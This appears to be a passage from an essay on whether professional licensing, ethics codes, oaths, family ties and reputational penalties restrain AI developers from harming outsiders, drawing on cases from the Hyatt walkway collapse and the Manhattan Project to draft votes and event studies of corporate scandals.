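In July 1981, two walkways fell onto a crowded hotel lobby in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The engineers had approved a change to the steel rods holding up the walkways, without noticing that it doubled the load on a critical joint. No court convicted them of a crime, but Missouri's licensing board took away the licences of two of them. It could do so because engineers there need a licence to practise, the board can withdraw it, and the profession recognises a duty that these engineers had plainly failed to meet.

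For outsiders, the most important question about a professional duty is whom it protects. A doctor's main duty is to the patient, who chose the doctor and can usually leave. The guests in the lobby had never hired an engineer, but the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States covers people like them by putting the public's safety ahead of the wishes of clients and employers. It also requires engineers who are overruled on a matter of life and death to notify the proper authority.

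Engineering licensing has a large gap, because most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers. AI researchers are more like these engineers, who design products such as cars and phones, than like the licensed engineers who design bridges.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, set out how far AI development was from being a profession. At least 84 initiatives had by then published ethical principles for AI, and many of these principles closely resembled those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work in medicine because of four things that AI development lacked:

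- **A common aim.** Doctors are supposed to put the patient's health first. Developers in private companies owe their main duty to shareholders, and they have no equivalent of a patient.
- **A shared history.** Medicine rewrote its rules after scandals such as the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis, so its codes describe good and bad conduct in detail.
- **Proven methods.** Ethics committees, precedents and hospital policies turn a principle into a decision about a particular case. AI developers had to work out for themselves what a word like "fair" required.
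- **Accountability.** A negligent doctor can face a malpractice suit or lose the right to practise. Computing's main professional societies, the ACM and the IEEE, can only expel a member, who can then carry on working.

Methods have improved most since 2019. Frontier developers now routinely test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, but they still largely choose the tests and the pass marks themselves. Licensing has gone backwards. American engineering boards dropped their licensing exam in software engineering in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in six years. Mittelstadt had suggested starting with licences for people who build high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. A licence like that could give an engineer grounds to refuse work on a surveillance contract, but none exists.

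Accountability has improved mainly through whistleblower law. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, describes the need for it in *Principles for the AGI Race*. OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company. Saunders feared that OpenAI could fire a dissenting member of its internal safety group and then use such an agreement to stop that person from warning the public or the government. OpenAI dropped these terms after they became public.

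California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers. Since August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

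These laws would do little about catastrophes that would spare AI developers. California counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage, and only if it happens in one of a few listed ways. Mass unemployment and surveillance aren't on the list. A cyberattack is on it only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight, so a blackout that a militia planned and directed might not count. Whistleblower laws in general protect people who report that a company is breaking the law, so they wouldn't cover an employee who reported a lawful sale to a repressive government. They also only permit employees to speak, while the engineers' code requires it.

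### Codes and oaths without a licence

A code of ethics that isn't backed by a professional licence has to rely on persuasion. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour at work. Codes helped only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the best-known code of ethics in computing. The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer, and to say what they would do in 11 situations, most of them based on real dilemmas. They told about half of the participants that the ACM code was central to the company's culture, and showed them a short version of it. They told the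 others only that the company had strong ethical standards. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers of students or professionals in any of the 11 situations.

One of the situations involved harm to outsiders. It resembled the Volkswagen scandal known as Dieselgate, in which the company's software detected emissions tests and cut the cars' pollution only during the tests. The extra pollution caused an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States. Of the professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 out of 49 were willing to write test-evading software, compared with 21 out of 56 of those who hadn't.

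The experiment included so few professionals that the margin of error on that comparison is nearly 20 percentage points either way, so it could have missed a moderate effect. The control group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a vague one and didn't test the effect of having no code. But 40% of experienced developers said they would write the software, and since the choice was hypothetical, they had nothing to gain by saying so.

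Knowing about a real scandal seemed to help more. None of the 19 students who mentioned Dieselgate after the questionnaire had been willing to write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. Students who follow the news may be more scrupulous anyway, so the story may not have changed their minds. Still, the pattern fits Mittelstadt's point about medicine, where the rules keep particular disasters in memory.

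Oaths have done somewhat better than codes. *Truth Telling Under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which participants could earn money by lying, and some first signed a solemn promise to tell the truth. The oath halved the number of falsehoods when participants were reminded that a false statement is a lie. It had a weaker effect when the instructions used neutral language. People under oath also took longer to decide whether to lie.

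A much larger test found smaller effects. In *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content*, Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tried 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States who were playing an online game about paying tax. Ten of the oaths raised compliance by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the other eleven had no significant effect.

These experiments test honesty, and it is usually easy to tell whether a statement is a lie but much harder to tell whether training a more capable model breaks a promise to benefit humanity. An oath for AI researchers would probably work better if it made specific commitments, such as never approving a safety report the signer believes is misleading.

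Outside laboratory experiments, oaths usually come with penalties, so it is hard to know how much the promise itself achieves, as Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior* points out. One of its examples is the oath the Netherlands requires of people who work in banking. Employees who break it can be fined or temporarily banned from the industry. Bankers, like AI researchers, need no degree or licence, so AI companies could adopt the same arrangement without first agreeing on what training an AI researcher should have.

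### How professionals treat themselves and their clients

Estate agents and doctors are licensed and have legal duties to the people they serve. One way to see how well those duties work is to compare what these professionals do for clients with what they do for themselves.

Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, compared homes that American estate agents owned with similar homes that they sold for clients. The agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer. The likely reason was the commission. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100. An agent who owns the house keeps nearly all of that, but an agent selling for a client typically receives 1.5% of the price personally, and so gets only about $170 of it.

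If the extra days of work cost the agent $1,000 in time and trouble, a selfish agent will tell the client to accept the lower offer, but an agent with a concern weight of only about 0.08 would hold out for the better price. Taken at face value, the gap suggests that agents put very little weight on the interests of clients they meet in person and have a duty to serve.

However, the gap may not be real. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, first found the usual premium of 3 to 4% on agents' own homes in Phoenix and Atlanta. The premium dissipated when they accounted for the written descriptions in the listings, which contain details that standard housing data leave out. The published version, Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, reaches the same conclusion.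 Agents apparently own better homes than the earlier data showed, so explaining the prices requires neither greed nor superior knowledge on their part.

The evidence from childbirth is stronger. In *Physicians Treating Physicians*, Johnson and Rehavi (2016) studied births in California and Texas. Most American hospitals and obstetricians earn more from a caesarean section than from a vaginal birth. Medicare, for example, paid the doctor $369 more. Mothers who were doctors were 7 to 9% less likely to have a caesarean than other highly educated mothers. The difference came from operations that obstetricians recommended after labour had begun, when a patient has little time to ask for a second opinion. In Texas, most of the difference remained when the study compared patients of the same obstetrician.

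Johnson and Rehavi could separate the effect of financial incentives from the effect of patients' medical knowledge because insurers own some Californian hospitals. These hospitals pay nearly all their doctors a salary and save money when there are fewer operations. Mothers who weren't doctors had a caesarean rate almost 5 percentage points lower in these hospitals than in others. Mothers who were doctors had about the same rate in both kinds of hospital. The hospitals' financial incentives therefore affected only the patients who couldn't judge the advice for themselves.

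In Texas, mothers who were doctors in specialties relevant to childbirth had a caesarean rate about 4 percentage points lower than mothers who weren't doctors. For doctors in other specialties, the rate was only about 1 point lower. Johnson and Rehavi can't entirely rule out that obstetricians simply took more care over colleagues, but that should have benefited both groups of doctors. The doctors also don't seem to have avoided caesareans by taking more risks, since they and their babies generally had fewer complications.

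In childbirth, self-interest and information each explain part of the gap. Payment biases obstetricians' advice, and a patient who knows enough can resist it. Probably few obstetricians decide to operate on a stranger for $369, but the money may tip their judgement in borderline cases without their noticing.

Professionals also choose differently for themselves than for others when they earn nothing from the difference. In *Physicians recommend different treatments for patients than they would choose for themselves*, Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011) gave American primary care doctors a choice between two treatments for a serious illness. One offered a better chance of survival but a risk of unpleasant side effects. The researchers randomly assigned some doctors to choose for themselves and others to advise a patient. As InSight+ (2011) reports, doctors were more willing to accept the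 higher risk of death for themselves than for patients. In *Do Surgeons Treat Their Patients Like They Would Treat Themselves?*, surgeons recommended surgery to 44.2% of patients and chose it for themselves in 38.5% of cases, a gap small enough that different preferences could explain it.

An expert's own choice is not always the best one either. In *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022) found that Swedish doctors and their close relatives followed official medication guidelines 3.8 percentage points less often than other patients did.

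Professionals sometimes harm their clients even when they treat them as they treat themselves. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) examined Canadian advisers who put clients into expensive, poorly diversified funds and traded too often. The advisers invested their own money in the same way, earned similarly bad net returns of about −3% a year, and continued after leaving the industry. They gave bad advice because they believed in it. An AI developer who uses their own model every day, and would happily let their own children use it, may be just as sincerely mistaken about it.

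Outsiders are in a worse position than any of these clients. A mother who understands childbirth can refuse an operation, and an ordinary patient can at least complain afterwards. Nobody asks a villager whether an AI company should release a model that could help shut down the local power station, so the villager could not refuse even with perfect information.

### The scientists who built the atomic bomb

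The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, is the best-documented case of scientists making a weapon that would kill other people and not themselves. Many joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. The project had no professional code for such work, and strict secrecy kept most staff from discussing it with outsiders.

By late 1944, Allied intelligence had learned that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, heard this from his superior, James Chadwick, and asked to leave. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, had shaken him that March by remarking over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Security officers had a file that accused Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviets. He showed that the accusations were false, but he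 had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. Rotblat left in December and is generally thought to be the only scientist who quit the project on moral grounds before the bombs were dropped.

Rotblat's 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* described why the other scientists stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought that any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed that the bomb would save many American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that saying so would hurt their careers. Rotblat thought that even these groups were a minority, and that most scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let others decide how their work was used. Of these reasons, only saving American lives involved concern for other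 people, and those people were on the scientists' own side.

Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of their work by the spring of 1945 and had more time to think about its consequences. In June, a committee of seven under the physicist James Franck warned the government against a surprise attack on Japan. The Franck Report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island. It argued mainly that a surprise attack would destroy trust in the United States and start an arms race, which would leave crowded American cities exposed to the same weapon. The scientists may have chosen this argument because they thought it would persuade officials, but it appeals more to Americans' own safety than to concern for the Japanese.

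A panel of four senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, advised the government that no demonstration was likely to end the war and that they saw no acceptable alternative to military use of the bomb. They added that scientists had no special competence to solve political and military problems. That can be an honest admission of limited expertise, but it also let the people who best understood the bomb leave the decision to others.

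The Chicago physicist Leo Szilard then organised a petition to President Truman. Its final version is dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first bomb test, and has 70 signatures, including Szilard's. The signatories asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed terms of surrender and refused them, and even then to weigh the moral responsibilities. The petition went up through official channels and never reached Truman. Saunders notes that Groves responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

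The signatories' colleagues were divided. When the laboratory's director polled 150 of the Chicago scientists that month, 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective militarily. Another 46% preferred a "military demonstration" in Japan, followed by a chance to surrender before full use of the weapon. That phrase could have covered an attack on a city. The remaining 39% wanted a demonstration away from Japan or no use at all. The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of the year.

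Rotblat's departure meets the three conditions for restraint to count as evidence: the victims would be strangers, no law required him to leave, and he gave up a place among the best physicists in the world and was suspected of spying. But his departure changed nothing, because the project could easily replace him. The petitioners risked less and had no more effect. If a profession had been able to forbid its members to work on the bomb once the German threat had gone, Rotblat's refusal might have had some effect, though a government at war would probably have overruled the ban.

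The German threat had justified the project at Los Alamos, but there was no plan for stopping, and the work went on after the threat disappeared. Saunders, who eventually resigned from OpenAI, draws lessons from this history for people at AI companies. Saunders argues that anyone who joins a race to keep a worse competitor from winning should write down in advance what would make them stop, and should keep checking how close the competitor really is. Saunders also wants people with no money or power at stake to take part in the riskiest decisions, because those who have spent years building something find it hard to think clearly about its dangers.

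### The biologists who paused

Thirty years later, another group of scientists did stop. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put genes from a monkey virus that caused tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 a colleague, Robert Pollack, called him and objected that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment.

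In July 1974, Berg and ten other leading biologists published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for experiments judged more dangerous. For riskier experiments, scientists would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Those at the meeting also agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments for the time being.

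The pause, often held up as a model for AI, delayed research that ambitious biologists badly wanted to do, but much of the harm they feared would have fallen on them. If a strain of *E. coli* could cause cancer, it would probably have infected the person holding the flask first, and then that person's colleagues and family. On the last evening of the conference, lawyers explained that a laboratory whose bacteria made someone ill could face ruinous lawsuits. Many of the biologists also hoped that regulating themselves would keep Congress from regulating them.

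Participants in the conference said much less about harms that would fall only on other people. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of human beings off the agenda, partly because they doubted the meeting had time to settle such questions. At the time, the Soviet Union was setting up a huge secret biological weapons programme, which a voluntary agreement about laboratory safety could not stop.

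The scientists also gave up much less by pausing than a frontier developer would. The pause covered a few types of experiment for about seven months, in a field of academics funded mostly by public grants. Genentech, the first company founded to make products with recombinant DNA, didn't yet exist. Because nearly everyone stopped at once, few scientists had to fear that a rival would publish first.

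The rules lasted because funding depended on them. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's main funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, without his university's approval. The NIH withdrew some of his funding, and he resigned as head of his division. His patients were foreigners with little influence in Los Angeles, but the funder could still punish him for what he had done to them. A frontier AI developer gets most of its money from investors and customers, who have no such rules to enforce.

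## Concern for children and family

Love of family can restrain AI developers who care little about strangers, even without a licensing board, code of conduct or funder to enforce it. In the decision rule, it works as though the developer bore a slightly larger share of the harm, because most parents mind harm to their child at least as much as harm to themselves. It also gives developers a reason to care about harm they don't expect to live to see, such as a catastrophe in 2080 for a founder now aged 60, whose grandchildren will probably still be alive then.

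Concern for family extends to only a few more people, though, and the developer can protect them without protecting anyone else. Suppose a product would earn a founder $1 billion but endanger their two children and a million others. Dropping it would protect all the children but cost the founder $1 billion. If the founder could shield their own two for $10 million, love of family would be a reason to do that and continue with the product. Love of family would stop the project only if shielding the family were impossible or cost more than the project is worth.

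Developers can easily shield their families from most of the harms that would spare the developers themselves. A blackout in a distant country would not affect a founder's children, and they could live on their inheritance if software took over most jobs. Extinction would kill them however rich they were, but it would kill the founder too, so love of family only strengthens a fear the founder already has.

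### Legislators with sons of draft age

The best evidence on how family changes powerful people's decisions comes from the US Congress. In *No Kin In The Game*, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) tested whether legislators were less willing to draft young men when their own sons might have to go. They compared legislators with a draft-age son to those with a daughter of the same age. A child's sex is close to random, so the two groups should otherwise have voted alike.

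They found 248 roll-call votes on conscription from 1917 to 1974, covering both world wars, Korea and Vietnam, and could tell from newspaper reports which side favoured the draft in 140 of them. They used census records, obituaries and other sources to identify the families of almost all the 2,287 legislators who took part, with 5,737 children between them. The main comparison covers 103 votes and the 1,427 legislators who had at least one child in or near the draft ages.

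Legislators with a draft-age son voted for conscription 56% of the time, compared with 63% for those with only daughters of that age. After the researchers adjusted for family size and, in some versions, for party, age and the particular vote, the gap was 7 to 11 percentage points, about as large as the difference associated with belonging to the president's party. There was no gap on votes unrelated to the draft, so having sons had not simply made these legislators more reluctant to fight. The true effect may be larger, because a daughter's husband could also be called up.

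On average, legislators became more supportive of conscription once their sons were too old to serve. A year after their youngest son passed the age limit, they were about 12.5 percentage points more likely to support it than a year before, though the estimate for that single year is imprecise. A separate comparison of legislators whose only son was just under or just over the limit found a jump of 18.8 points, and the same test on daughters found nothing. McGuirk told Tufts Now that if you change politicians' private incentives, "they will change how they vote." If fear for their sons had led these legislators to study what war does to soldiers and oppose conscription for everybody's sake, their opposition should have lasted after their sons passed the limit.

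Legislators with daughters still voted against conscription 37% of the time, perhaps partly out of concern for other people's sons. The results don't show which votes were right. In August 1941, four months before Pearl Harbor, the House extended drafted soldiers' service by a single vote. A father who voted no to protect his son would have been helping to send much of the army home.

The gap does show that legislators' concern for other people's sons was too weak to make their own sons irrelevant to the vote. McGuirk and his co-authors put the chance that a man registered for the draft would die in battle at about 0.2%. If a draft exposed 10 million men to that risk, and a legislator cared about each of them 1% as much as about his own son, his total concern for them would equal his concern for 100,000 sons. Adding his own son would raise that total by 0.001%, which would hardly ever change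 a vote. Since having a son of draft age changed 7 to 11 votes in every 100, these legislators can't have been adding up their concern for strangers in this way. Their behaviour fits the ceiling on concern that Schumacher and colleagues found in the laboratory.

Exposure also affected policy. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that if every legislator had had a son at risk, 30 of the 88 votes in favour of conscription would have gone the other way. These include the Senate's votes to reject a 1970 proposal that would in effect have ended the draft and a 1971 proposal to withdraw from southeast Asia altogether. When an AI company decides about a harm that would fall on another continent, everyone making the decision is like a legislator with daughters, because their own children would not be at risk.

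A legislator with a son of draft age could reduce the danger by using his influence or getting his son into the National Guard. That took some effort and political capital, and the remaining risk was still enough to change votes. A founder worth $20 billion can usually shield a child much more easily.

### Executives with daughters

Love for one child might also change how a parent sees other people. Cronqvist and Yu (2017) open *Shaped by Their Daughters* with a line from Meta chief Mark Zuckerberg's letter to his daughter about "the world we hope you live in." They then test whether chief executives with daughters run more socially responsible companies. They reason that parents absorb some of their children's preferences, and that women on average care more about other people's welfare.

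One study matched data from 1992 to 2012 on 416 chief executives of S&P 500 companies and their 1,084 children to a standard set of social responsibility ratings. A company whose chief executive had a daughter scored about 9.1% higher, compared with the median firm. This difference was roughly a quarter of the difference associated with having a female chief executive, and it was similar when a company changed chief executives. It was largest for diversity, but ratings on the environment and the treatment of employees were also higher.

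The environmental result is the most encouraging for outsiders, since pollution mostly harms people who don't work for the company. But a rating measures policies and programmes rather than harm prevented, and a company can improve its score without giving up a profitable product. According to the NZ Herald, Cronqvist also left out the chief executives who had no children, fewer than 5% of the total, so the study can't show whether having a child at all makes an executive more careful.

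Research on politicians probably made the effect of daughters look more general than it is. Ebonya Washington reported in 2008 that members of Congress with daughters voted more liberally, especially on reproductive rights. Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, studied the eight Congresses before Washington's four and the eight after, and found no effect in either period. They found the effect only among the members Washington had studied, and in the notes to their replication data they call her result a "statistical aberration". In a survey of ordinary Americans, Conley and Rauscher, in *The Effect of Daughters on Partisanship*, found that daughters made their parents more conservative.

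The evidence on managers has held up better. In *Daddy's Girl*, Ronchi and Smith (2026) used Danish records from 1992 to 2017 to follow workplaces that had a single male manager and typically about a dozen employees. When a manager had a first daughter rather than a son, women's earnings at his workplace rose by 4.4% relative to men's and their employment by 2.9%. Later daughters made no detectable difference. The change began almost at once, long before the girl could look for a job, so the managers can't have been acting only for their own daughters' benefit. Ronchi and Smith contrast this with the legislators, whose opposition to conscription faded once their sons were safe.

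Swedish companies show a similar pattern. In companies founded between 2004 and 2017, the proportion of women employed rose by an average of 11% after a male founder or chief executive had a daughter rather than a son, according to Jönköping University's *Daughters make companies more gender-equal* (2023). The timing differed, however, as the change came only once fathers had seen the inequality their daughters faced.

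So a child can widen a manager's concern beyond the family, but the Danish managers gave up very little. They mostly hired women in place of men with similar education, hours and pay, and their firms performed about as well as before. They also met these women every day, and the women may have reminded them of their daughters. A villager on another continent would neither meet an AI developer every day nor remind him of his daughter, and protecting villagers from an AI model could require its developer to give up a great deal.

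Family can also make a manager less generous. *Fatherhood and Managerial Style* (Dahl, Dezsö and Ross, 2012) studied more than 10,000 Danish firms from 1996 to 2006, when 1,383 male chief executives had 1,592 children. After a birth, employees earned about 0.2% less than they otherwise would have, or roughly $100 a year, while the chief executive paid himself more. A son lowered employees' pay by 0.4%. If the first child was a daughter, pay rose by 1.1% for female employees and 0.6% for male employees. Men can roughly choose when to have a child but not its sex, so the difference between sons and daughters is stronger causal evidence than the overall fall in pay. Dahl and colleagues think that fathers were keeping more of the firm's resources for their growing families. A billionaire founder has less need to provide for a family, but might still want to leave a child a larger company or a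 more famous name.

### What AI leaders say about their own children

Altman became a father in February 2025. He said in an interview that June that it had "totally rewired all of my priorities" (Smith, 2025, *Sam Altman says colleagues are glad he's a dad now*). Many people had told him they were pleased, because they expected him to make better decisions for humanity. Altman said he had wanted to get it right before he had a child, and still did. If he is right about himself, fatherhood may have added little to his restraint. OpenAI's record doesn't settle the question. The company has since removed the cap on its investors' returns but also shelved a flagship model, and it might have done both under a childless chief executive.

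He returned to the subject in a 2026 interview with the podcaster Laurie Segall, which Fox News covered. People often ask him whether he now feels more responsibility not to destroy the world with AI, and he said that avoiding this was his highest priority. Since that disaster would spare nobody, his answer is little evidence of how he would treat a danger that threatened only other people's children.

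Segall told Altman that in a sense he was raising her son too, because his technology would become part of every aspect of her son's life. Altman replied that he hoped she didn't let him use it yet. He said his own son wouldn't use AI "for a while" and that for now he wanted him to play in the dirt. He was also worried about small children with iPads and algorithmic feeds. According to BlueSky Thinking, Steve Jobs had kept the iPad from his own children and told a reporter that the family limited technology at home.

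This evidence does not show that either man is a hypocrite. A product can suit adults and not toddlers, and Altman gave another parent the same advice in public. But a parent who runs a company and rations its product at home may have one less reason to change it. If Altman could not keep AI away from his son, he would have to make it safe for all small children. Instead, children are protected only if their own parents keep them away from it. The two cases show executives shielding their families from fairly mild dangers, but not how far they would rely on shielding if lives were at stake.

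A parent's hopes for a child can also be a reason to build AI. A month before Altman's child was born, Fortune (2025) reported his remark that the child would never be smarter than AI and would find that natural. He told Segall that he loved the idea of his son growing up with computers that could do anything he wanted. Amodei's interest in AI also grew partly out of diseases that had affected his family. A developer who expects AI to give their children a wonderful life will want it to arrive while the children are young enough to enjoy it.

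### Harm to descendants decades away

Parents who worry about AI are mostly thinking of children who are already alive. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder, who was walking home from her children's elementary school when she read AI insiders' warnings of human extinction and stopped in the street. Slower harms could reach people who haven't been born yet. A government that uses AI to identify every dissident might stay in power for generations, and families that lose their livelihoods may have nothing to pass on.

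The gap between legislators with sons and those with daughters was widest when McGuirk and his co-authors included children up to four years too young for the draft, and it narrowed when they added those who were five years too young. Wartime conscription lasted 4.6 years on average, so these fathers seem to have looked about as far ahead as the danger was likely to last. This is good evidence of foresight over a few years, but not over decades.

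Over several generations, a family grows while affection for each member presumably weakens. If everyone has two children, a founder will have four grandchildren and 16 great-great-grandchildren. If the founder cares half as much about each person in a generation as about each person in the one before, every generation has the same total weight. Impatience could still remove most of the concern for later generations. Someone who discounts the future by 3% a year counts a harm a century away at about a twentieth of the same harm today.

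Distant descendants are also harder to shield, because nobody can choose where their great-great-grandchildren will live or whom their grandchildren will marry. Each great-great-grandchild will normally have 15 other great-great-grandparents, most of them strangers to the founder. The only dependable way to look after such a child is to look after the society it will be born into, so over enough generations, love of family comes to resemble concern for strangers. But the founder can also more easily leave the job to the other 15. And people tend to marry people who live nearby, so a village on another continent may have no connection with the founder's family for centuries.

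A trust fund can support a founder's grandchildren if they can't find work, as long as the courts still enforce it, but it protects them much less from a repressive government, which can confiscate the money. A founder who sells surveillance software to their own government can't know who will be running it in 40 years, or whether one of their grandchildren will be a dissident by then. Selling the same software to a police force on the other side of the world carries much less of that risk.

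## Reputation when the victims are not customers

A founder may have no family ties to a village that their company's model helps to black out, but people whose opinion the founder needs or wants can still hear about the blackout. The company's reputation affects the terms it gets from the customers, investors, suppliers and recruits who choose to deal with it, so losing that reputation costs money. The founder also has a reputation among peers and with posterity, and can lose it even while sales grow.

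The prospect of losing business can restrain even a company whose managers care about nobody. The decision rule subtracts this loss from the private gain, as it did the loss from breaking a promise. But the restraint works only if customers and investors care about the harm, and the victims may be neither.

### Measuring lost business

A scandal can cost a company business for years, and nobody can observe those lost sales directly. Economists estimate them from the share price, because investors who expect a company to sell less or pay more for capital will value it less as soon as they hear the news. The method, called an event study, has three steps:

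1. Estimate how the shares would have moved without the news, from how they usually move with the market.
2. Subtract this from the actual movement, and convert the difference into money.
3. Take away fines, compensation and any other direct costs. What remains is the reputational loss.

Suppose a regulator announces that a company worth £10 billion has misled its customers. The company's shares usually move in line with the market, but that day they fall by 2% while the market rises by 0.5%. The abnormal fall is 2.5%, or £250 million. If the company has to pay a £20 million fine and £30 million in compensation, the remaining £200 million is the reputational loss. Had the shares stayed level while the market rose, the abnormal fall would have been £50 million, all of it explained by the fine and compensation.

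An event study captures only what surprises investors. If they already thought badly of a company, its share price may hardly react to proof that they were right. The method also needs a company with traded shares and a clear date for the news. Anthropic did not sell shares to the public until November 2026, so it had no share price to study when its earlier disputes broke out.

### Who the victims were

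British financial regulators used to handle cases in a way that made reputational losses unusually easy to isolate. They kept an investigation secret until it was over, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. British shareholders also rarely sue. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) started with 341 enforcement announcements from 2001 to January 2011. They dropped those about individuals and unlisted companies, and those where the news had leaked or the costs were unclear, which left 40.

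In 26 of the 40 cases, the company had harmed its own customers or investors, for example by selling them unsuitable financial products. In the other 14 it had harmed third parties, for example by manipulating the market or by failing to guard against money laundering.

| Average, as a share of the company's value | Customers or investors harmed | Third parties harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal change in share value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
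| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | none |
| Change left after fine and compensation | −2.31% | +0.43% |

Across all 40 cases, reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they differed by who was harmed. Companies that harmed customers or investors had reputational losses of about 18 times their average fine. Those that harmed third parties paid larger fines but had no measurable reputational loss, only a small gain that was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

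Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott suggested in 1993 why a firm's reputation suffers less when its victims are not its customers. Customers who learn that a bank mis-sold pensions may worry that it will cheat them too, but if they learn that it handled a dictator's stolen money, they can still expect the same service as before. The people the dictator robbed would gladly punish the bank, but they have no business to withdraw from it.

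Fourteen cases are too few to rule out a modest penalty, and few people would get angry about badly reported share transactions. Pollution is closer to the harms that AI could do to outsiders. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies which broke environmental laws lost significant market value, but only about as much as their legal penalties would explain. The details here come from an asset manager's summary of the study, Mirova's *Do polluting firms pay a reputational price, or just the fine?* The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Shares fell by 1.69% on average when the press first reported an allegation. But in the 148 cases with penalty data, legal costs averaged 2.26% of the company's value and the share loss averaged only 0.62%, which left no loss to attribute to reputation. When the researchers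 excluded cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the loss remained unexplained, but that portion was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The share loss rose with the fine or damages and had no clear relation to the kind of harm. For fraud, where the victims do business with the company, the same researchers had earlier attributed more than 90% of the penalty to lost reputation.

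Investors might have become less tolerant of pollution since 2000. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) reproduced the original result and then repeated the study on newer cases. Share prices fell by less than before, and there was still no significant reputational loss on average. Brady's earlier undergraduate thesis, *Investor Assessment of Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2018), suggested that investors were paying more attention to companies' environmental records and so were less often surprised. But the 2019 paper reports that penalties had shrunk relative to the companies' value, which could explain the smaller falls without any change in attitudes. A fine would be an even smaller fraction of an AI company's value. At $83 a share, Anthropic is worth about $1.4 trillion, so a $1 billion fine would be less than 0.1%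 of its value.

### When investors did punish harm to strangers

The main evidence against Karpoff's explanation comes from mining. In *The Value of Names*, Kreitmeir, Lane and Raschky collected 354 assassinations of activists involved in disputes over mines, in 31 countries between 1998 and 2019. The victims included indigenous leaders, clergy and teachers, and seldom had business dealings with the mining company. The researchers looked at publicly traded companies that news or human rights reports had named in connection with a killing. Being named didn't mean a company had taken part.

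In the ten days after a killing, the named companies lost an average of 2.0% of their value relative to the market. The median loss was over $100 million, and the shares had not recovered 90 days later. No court had convicted or fined any of the companies, so legal costs can't explain the fall.

This is much more encouraging for outsiders than the pollution studies, but the penalty depended heavily on circumstances. According to a June 2026 summary by Kreitmeir and colleagues, it appeared only when there was little other news, and companies that operated near a killing but weren't named avoided it. Hedge funds sold some of their shares, while pension funds didn't. New contracts with customers in countries with strong civil liberties fell by about a fifth (a 2025 draft had put the drop at 32%). Customers in authoritarian countries didn't cut their purchases, and some may have bought more.

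Kreitmeir and colleagues chose to study assassinations partly because they are clear and shocking wrongs. If any foreign scandal damages a company's reputation, these killings should, so most other scandals will probably do less damage.

The killings also continued. Companies that supplied a larger share of a country's mining royalties were more likely to be linked to one, which suggests that people in those countries had their own reasons to protect the mines. An AI developer has more control than a mining company because it can add safeguards to its model or refuse a sale, so a penalty would at least fall on someone able to prevent the next attack.

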